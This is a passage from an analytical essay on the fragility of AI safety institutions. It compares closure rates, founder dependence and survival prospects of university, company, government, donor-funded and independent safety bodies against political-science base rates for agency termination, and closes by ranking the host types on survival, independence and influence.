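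Governments have a wider choice, but outright abolition is expensive. *Political Learning from Rare Events* (Carpenter and Lewis, 2004) notes that a government ending an American agency has to pay severance and help staff relocate, and may have to give politicians who like the agency something in return for their consent. Much of the work then continues elsewhere, so the savings are small. The paper cites Hazel O'Leary, who as energy secretary in 1996 defended her department against abolition by pointing to an official estimate that an earlier plan to abolish it would have saved only $3.5 million. The US institute costs $10 million a year, and several agencies use its tests. The White House renamed it and paused its reports at almost no cost.

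The easiest ways for hosts to weaken or close these institutions also differ in speed. Oxford took about four years to close the Future of Humanity Institute, whereas OpenAI disbanded Superalignment within days of its leaders' departure. The White House removed a director of the US AI Safety Institute just as quickly but took longer to change the institute's mission. FTX's grantees had almost no warning before the company collapsed.

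Advance warning is much more useful to an institution that can move its staff and money without asking its host. The Future of Humanity Institute had the longest warning but could do the least with it, because the faculty controlled its contracts and its grant. The managers of the Long-Term Future Fund controlled their remaining money, so they could use the time they had.

Some of the failures are easier to reverse than others. Carpenter and Lewis consider it virtually impossible to recreate an agency after abolishing it. A future president could let the US institute publish again within a day of being inaugurated, because the office, its budget and its agreements with companies still exist. OpenAI could appoint a new head of Preparedness, although it would have to win back people who now have other jobs. Oxford would have to start from nothing. This is an argument for staying inside a government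 even in a bad position, at least while the technical staff remain. The argument is much weaker inside a university that is letting contracts expire.

### Founder dependence across hosts

Under every kind of host, some institutions depended on their founders, though for different things. At Oxford, Bostrom supplied the ideas and attracted the donors, but he had little power to save the institute because the faculty held the contracts.

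At OpenAI, Superalignment depended on Sutskever's standing with other executives, which he could lose quickly and did lose in a dispute about who should run the company. Having two leaders didn't protect Google's Ethical AI team, because the second protested against the treatment of the first and Google removed her too. DeepMind's founders had far more standing than Sutskever or the Google team's leaders, but they had already sold the company when they asked for legal independence.

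The founder of a government institute is usually a politician, and that politician's opponents may turn against its staff. Biden's connection with the US institute became a liability once Trump took office, but Sunak's connection with the UK's AISI did not, because Labour was willing to give him credit for it. Neither institute depended much on its first director.

The FTX Future Fund was the most completely dependent on its founder, whose fortune supplied its money. Dependence on Good Ventures was milder because its money was secure, but whole fields of research still depended on whether Moskovitz and Tuna had the time and inclination to defend them.

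Replacing a founder doesn't guarantee survival. The Global Priorities Institute closed even though Vivalt had already succeeded Greaves as director. CSER lost a director after eighteen months and stayed open, and GovAI did well after Dafoe left for DeepMind. His departure may even have saved GovAI, because it prompted the move out of Oxford. CHAI and MIRI have not yet lost their best-known figures.

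Founders probably made most of these failures worse without causing them, though FTX is the clear exception. A faculty freeze would have hurt even an institute with a more diplomatic director. According to one source, Superalignment was short of computing power even while Sutskever was influential.

### Closure rates by host

A closure rate is the number of closures divided by the number of institution-years observed. It is fairer than a count of survivors because it gives an institute that lasted 19 years more weight than a team that lasted ten months. The five university centres have been open for a combined 57 years and two have closed, a rate of 0.035 a year. At that rate, an institution would last about 28.5 years on average.

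The other hosts' rates depend heavily on what counts as a failure.

| Host | Institutions | Years | Closures only | Plus absorptions | Plus renamings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University | 5 | 57.0 | 2 (0.035) | 2 (0.035) | 2 (0.035) |
| Company | 9 | 27.6 | 1 (0.036) | 5 or 6 (0.18–0.22) | 5 or 6 (0.18–0.22) |
| Government | 6 | 15.6 | 0 | 0 | 3 (0.19) |
| Grant fund | 2 | 9.7 | 2 (0.21) | 2 (0.21) | 2 (0.21) |
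| Independent nonprofit | 3 | 34.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 (0.03) |
| All | 25 | 144.4 | 5 (0.035) | 9 or 10 (0.06–0.07) | 13 or 14 (0.09–0.10) |

Companies look as safe as universities if only closures count. Microsoft's is the only company team in the table whose last members lost their jobs. If absorptions also count, the companies' rate rises fivefold, or sixfold if Preparedness is included. The lower rate is relevant to a researcher who wants a salary and a laboratory, while anyone relying on a separate team to object to a launch should consider the higher one.

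Counting renamings as failures makes governments look as dangerous as companies, which is implausible. It adds a failure for AISI, which has grown since its name changed, and another for MIRI, which chose to drop the name Singularity Institute in 2013. Under Lewis's test, a new name alone is not a failure. The US institute would count once at most, for a government failure rate of at most 0.06.

Changes of legal status also make it hard to say when an institution has ended. Libgober (2020) asks whether an agency has really ended if its former staff do the same work under a new legal entity. If so, GovAI ended twice, when it left Oxford in 2021 and when it left Effective Ventures in 2024. GovAI kept its mission through both moves, so the table treats the years since 2021 as a single lifespan.

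The numbers are also very small. Two closures in 57 years give a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.004 to 0.13 closures a year. Among host types with at least a few failures each, the largest gap is between companies and universities. If the type of host made no difference, companies would still account for at least five of those seven endings about one time in 25. That would be fairly good evidence of a difference if the teams had been a random sample.

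Several of the company teams are in the table because their endings made the news, and adding quieter ones, such as Microsoft's remaining AI risk groups, would lower the rate of endings. But DeepMind and Anthropic account for 14 of the 27.6 company years. Without them, the rate would be around 0.4 a year, counting absorptions as endings, and the average team would last two and a half years.

The figure for grant funds is the least meaningful because it combines a fund that ended in fraud with one that was retired in an orderly way. The two cases have almost nothing in common except that both funds stopped making grants.

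### Why a clean record proves little

Governments and independent nonprofits have had no closures, but their true closure rates may not be close to zero. If an institution has a constant closure rate of *r* a year, its chance of surviving *T* years is e^(−*rT*). That chance falls to 5 per cent when *rT* is about 3, so the 95 per cent upper bound, the highest rate reasonably compatible with no closures, is about 3/*T*.

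In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend the same reasoning to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication. If none of *n* patients has had it, the risk per patient could still be as high as 3/*n*. They give this formula for more than 30 patients because the approximation is poor for very small groups.

For one body watched for three years, the upper bound is one failure a year. The US institute and AISI are each about three years old, so the survival of either one alone is compatible with an average life of just one year. For ten bodies watched for five years each, *T* is 50 and the bound falls to 0.06 failures a year, which means an average life of at least 17 years.

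The six government institutes have operated for a combined 15.6 years, which gives a bound of 0.19. The three nonprofits have operated for a combined 34.5 years, which gives a bound of 0.09, but MIRI accounts for 26 of those years, and without it the bound would be 0.35. The universities' observed rate of 0.035 is well below all of these bounds, so universities could be safer hosts than governments or independent nonprofits, despite their two closures.

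The calculation is also generous because it treats each year as an independent test. METR and GovAI may both suffer if the same few donors lose money. Governments copy one another, as they did in founding a cluster of institutes in 2023 and 2024, and could lose interest together. The risk may also change with age, and none of the government institutes is four years old yet.

### What happens to other organisations

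Government agencies are the best outside comparison, because political scientists have counted them for decades. In *The Politics of Agency Termination*, Lewis (2002) followed 426 American agencies created between 1946 and 1997 and found that 251 had ended by 1997. Lewis gives the share as 62 per cent, but 251 of 426 is 59 per cent, the figure given in The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths*.

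Across the 6,477 agency-years in Lewis's statistical model, agencies closed at a rate of about 3.9 per cent a year. The review by Kuipers and colleagues gives only 1.2 per cent for the same study, because it divides the share of agencies that ended by the number of calendar years. Most of the agencies did not exist for the whole period, so this method understates the yearly risk. The review's range of 0.4 to 3.1 per cent is too low for the same reason.

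Lewis was arguing against the belief that agencies hardly ever die, which rested partly on a 1976 study by Herbert Kaufman. Kaufman found that only 27 of 421 agencies had ended, but his sample left out every agency that had both opened and closed between 1923 and 1973. McAleese's list of AI safety organisations has much the same weakness.

The rate for safety institutions, 0.035 without absorptions, is slightly below Lewis's, but the comparison isn't quite fair because Lewis's definition includes some absorptions. In 1995, for instance, Congress eliminated the Bureau of Mines and its staff, but moved most of the National Biological Service's staff and functions into another agency. With absorptions, the safety institutions' rate is 0.06 to 0.07, less than twice Lewis's. On these figures, safety institutions are about as fragile as ordinary federal agencies or somewhat more so. However, Lewis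 excluded research institutions and purely advisory bodies, which most resemble a safety institute.

Lewis also measured what made agencies more likely to end. A president from a different party than the one in office at the agency's creation raised the yearly risk by about 67 per cent. The risk roughly doubled when one party held both the presidency and Congress. Agencies created by executive action were about twice as likely to end as those created by statute. All three conditions have applied to the US institute since January 2025. In Lewis's model the effects multiply, so the institute's risk would be nearly seven times that of an agency with none of them. Its survival as an office is therefore more surprising than its short life suggests. A separate line in the federal budget made no clear difference, so even AISI's much larger budget might not have protected the US institute.

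Two older research bodies had similar troubles. The Bureau of Agricultural Economics had published unwelcome forecasts of cotton prices, and President Eisenhower's agriculture secretary abolished it and moved its work elsewhere. The Office of Technology Assessment had technical expertise and had advised Congress on science and technology for 23 years, but Republicans closed it in 1995 after winning control of Congress. Carpenter and Lewis write that many Republicans resented its expansion into subjects such as health care.

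British evidence casts doubt on the importance of party. *Credibility and Agency Termination Under Parliamentarism* (Greasley and Hanretty, 2014) examined 723 public bodies at arm's length from ministers between 1985 and 2008. It found that a change of party did not raise the risk of termination, although the party in power changed only once in that period. Regulators lasted longest, which fits the paper's argument that a government damages its own credibility when it abolishes a body it set up to keep its promises. AISI has also survived a change of party, but it is neither a regulator nor at arm's length from ministers, so the paper's findings may not apply to it.

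A count of closures can miss cases where an institution survives but loses a function, as one of their examples shows. According to press reports, the government elected in 2010 considered abolishing the Food Standards Agency. It kept the agency but took away food labelling, a subject on which the agency had argued against retailers' interests.

Age is the other disputed factor. The sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe argued in 1965 that new organisations fail more often because they lack settled routines and a secure place among the bodies they deal with. The Kuipers review includes seven studies that tested this idea on public bodies. Four found that newness was harmful, two found that it was protective and one found no effect. Carpenter and Lewis found that American agencies were most at risk about five years after their creation. They suggest that politicians need time to learn whether an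 agency is incompetent or disloyal, because evidence is rare and often comes from a scandal or an accident.

The US institute and AISI will both be five years old in November 2028, the month of the next American presidential election. If the pattern holds for them, their safest years are ending. The upper bound for government institutes would fall to Lewis's rate of 0.039 after about 77 institution-years without a closure, which would require all six to stay open until early 2037.

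Kuipers and colleagues combine the studies and conclude that the bodies most likely to end are new or adolescent advisory organisations created by executive order. The US institute fits that description almost perfectly. The least likely to end are regulators that have a basis in law and are at least 12 years old, which the EU AI Office could be in 2036.

*The Life Cycle of Corporate Venture Capital* (2016) provides a base rate for companies. It studied the divisions that large American companies set up to invest in start-ups, which lasted a median of about four years and an average of six. A constant closure rate of about 0.17 a year would produce both figures, and the rate for company safety teams is 0.18 to 0.22 with absorptions included. The similarity suggests that companies treat their safety teams much like other small units outside the main business, though with so few safety teams,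 such a close match is partly luck. The parent companies typically closed their venture divisions once their own research had recovered, and neither failed investments nor a new chief executive explained the timing. A venture division can close after doing its job well because the company no longer needs it, whereas a safety team's job is supposed to become more important as the company's models improve.

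University centres are the only group in which safety institutions may have done worse than comparable bodies. Williams and Lewis (2010; a different Lewis), in *Post-Graduation Status of National Science Foundation Engineering Research Centers*, surveyed 33 American centres. The foundation had supported each for ten or eleven years, typically providing a third to a half of its money. After this funding ended, 27 were still running, though more than 80 per cent of the 33 had less money than before. All six that disbanded came from the programme's first four annual intakes. Centres from those years often spent their last years of funding applying for another award from the foundation, usually without success, instead of preparing for the funding to end.

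The survivors tended to have a committed university, a core of interested professors and teaching that the university valued. Williams and Lewis say this is their impression, not a statistical finding, but it supports CSER's decision to start a master's degree and is encouraging for CSET, which began looking for new donors before its main grant ran out. However, the engineering centres had the advantage of industrial sponsors, and all of them had already lasted a decade when the survey began to follow them. Two closures among five safety centres, both in the same faculty, are too few to show that the subject itself is the problem.

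Being new explains only some of the failures. The Future of Humanity Institute closed after 19 years, the Long-Term Future Fund after nine and the Global Priorities Institute after seven. The company teams were short-lived, but so are many small corporate units. Most of the record looks ordinary for small organisations with no statute, endowment or income of their own. The field may seem more fragile than it is because it has so few institutions that each closure removes a noticeable part of it.

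### Ranking the hosts

The table ranks hosts from 1 (best) to 5 on three separate measures, because an institution can survive for decades without affecting anything, or have great influence for only a year. Independence means the freedom to reach and publish unwelcome conclusions. Influence means the ability to change what AI companies and governments do.

| Host | Survival | Independence | Influence |
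|---|---|---|---|
| No host (independent nonprofit) | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| University | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Government | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Company | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Single donor | 5 | 3 | 5 |

Only the survival ranking is based on numbers, and they are weak. Independent nonprofits rank first mainly because of MIRI, and would rank lower if the count included small groups that closed unnoticed. Universities rank above governments, although only universities have had closures, because their record is more than three times as long and most of the engineering centres outlived their main grant. A reader who gives more weight to the absence of government closures could reasonably reverse the two. Companies rank fourth if absorption counts as failure, and level with universities if it doesn't.

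Universities rank first for independence. Oxford treated its institute badly, but the former staff complained about hiring, grants and paperwork, not interference with their conclusions. Independent nonprofits are slightly behind because they need donors, and those that test unreleased models also need companies' permission. METR has published harsh findings about Anthropic, but Anthropic removed much of the evidence behind one of its reports. Donors, who come next, can discourage people from writing something but usually cannot edit the result.

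Governments are the hardest to rank because the two cases are so different. AISI publishes freely, while the White House has stopped most of the US institute's reports. Fourth place is an average of the two, and AISI alone would rank higher. Companies rank last because they can control their employees' work, publications and jobs all at once.

The order is nearly reversed for influence. OpenAI's safety staff helped slow the company's most important model, though only because its executives agreed. No outside body is known to have slowed a model on its own authority. AISI, and METR where it has access, can show companies flaws they had missed. University researchers have influence mostly through their ideas, which can take years to spread, so universities might rank much higher over twenty years. Donors affect which research exists but have little direct effect on a company's next release.

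The EU AI Office could change the ranking, because it can restrict or recall a model without the company's agreement. If the Commission lets the Office use that power against a large company, governments would arguably rank first for influence.
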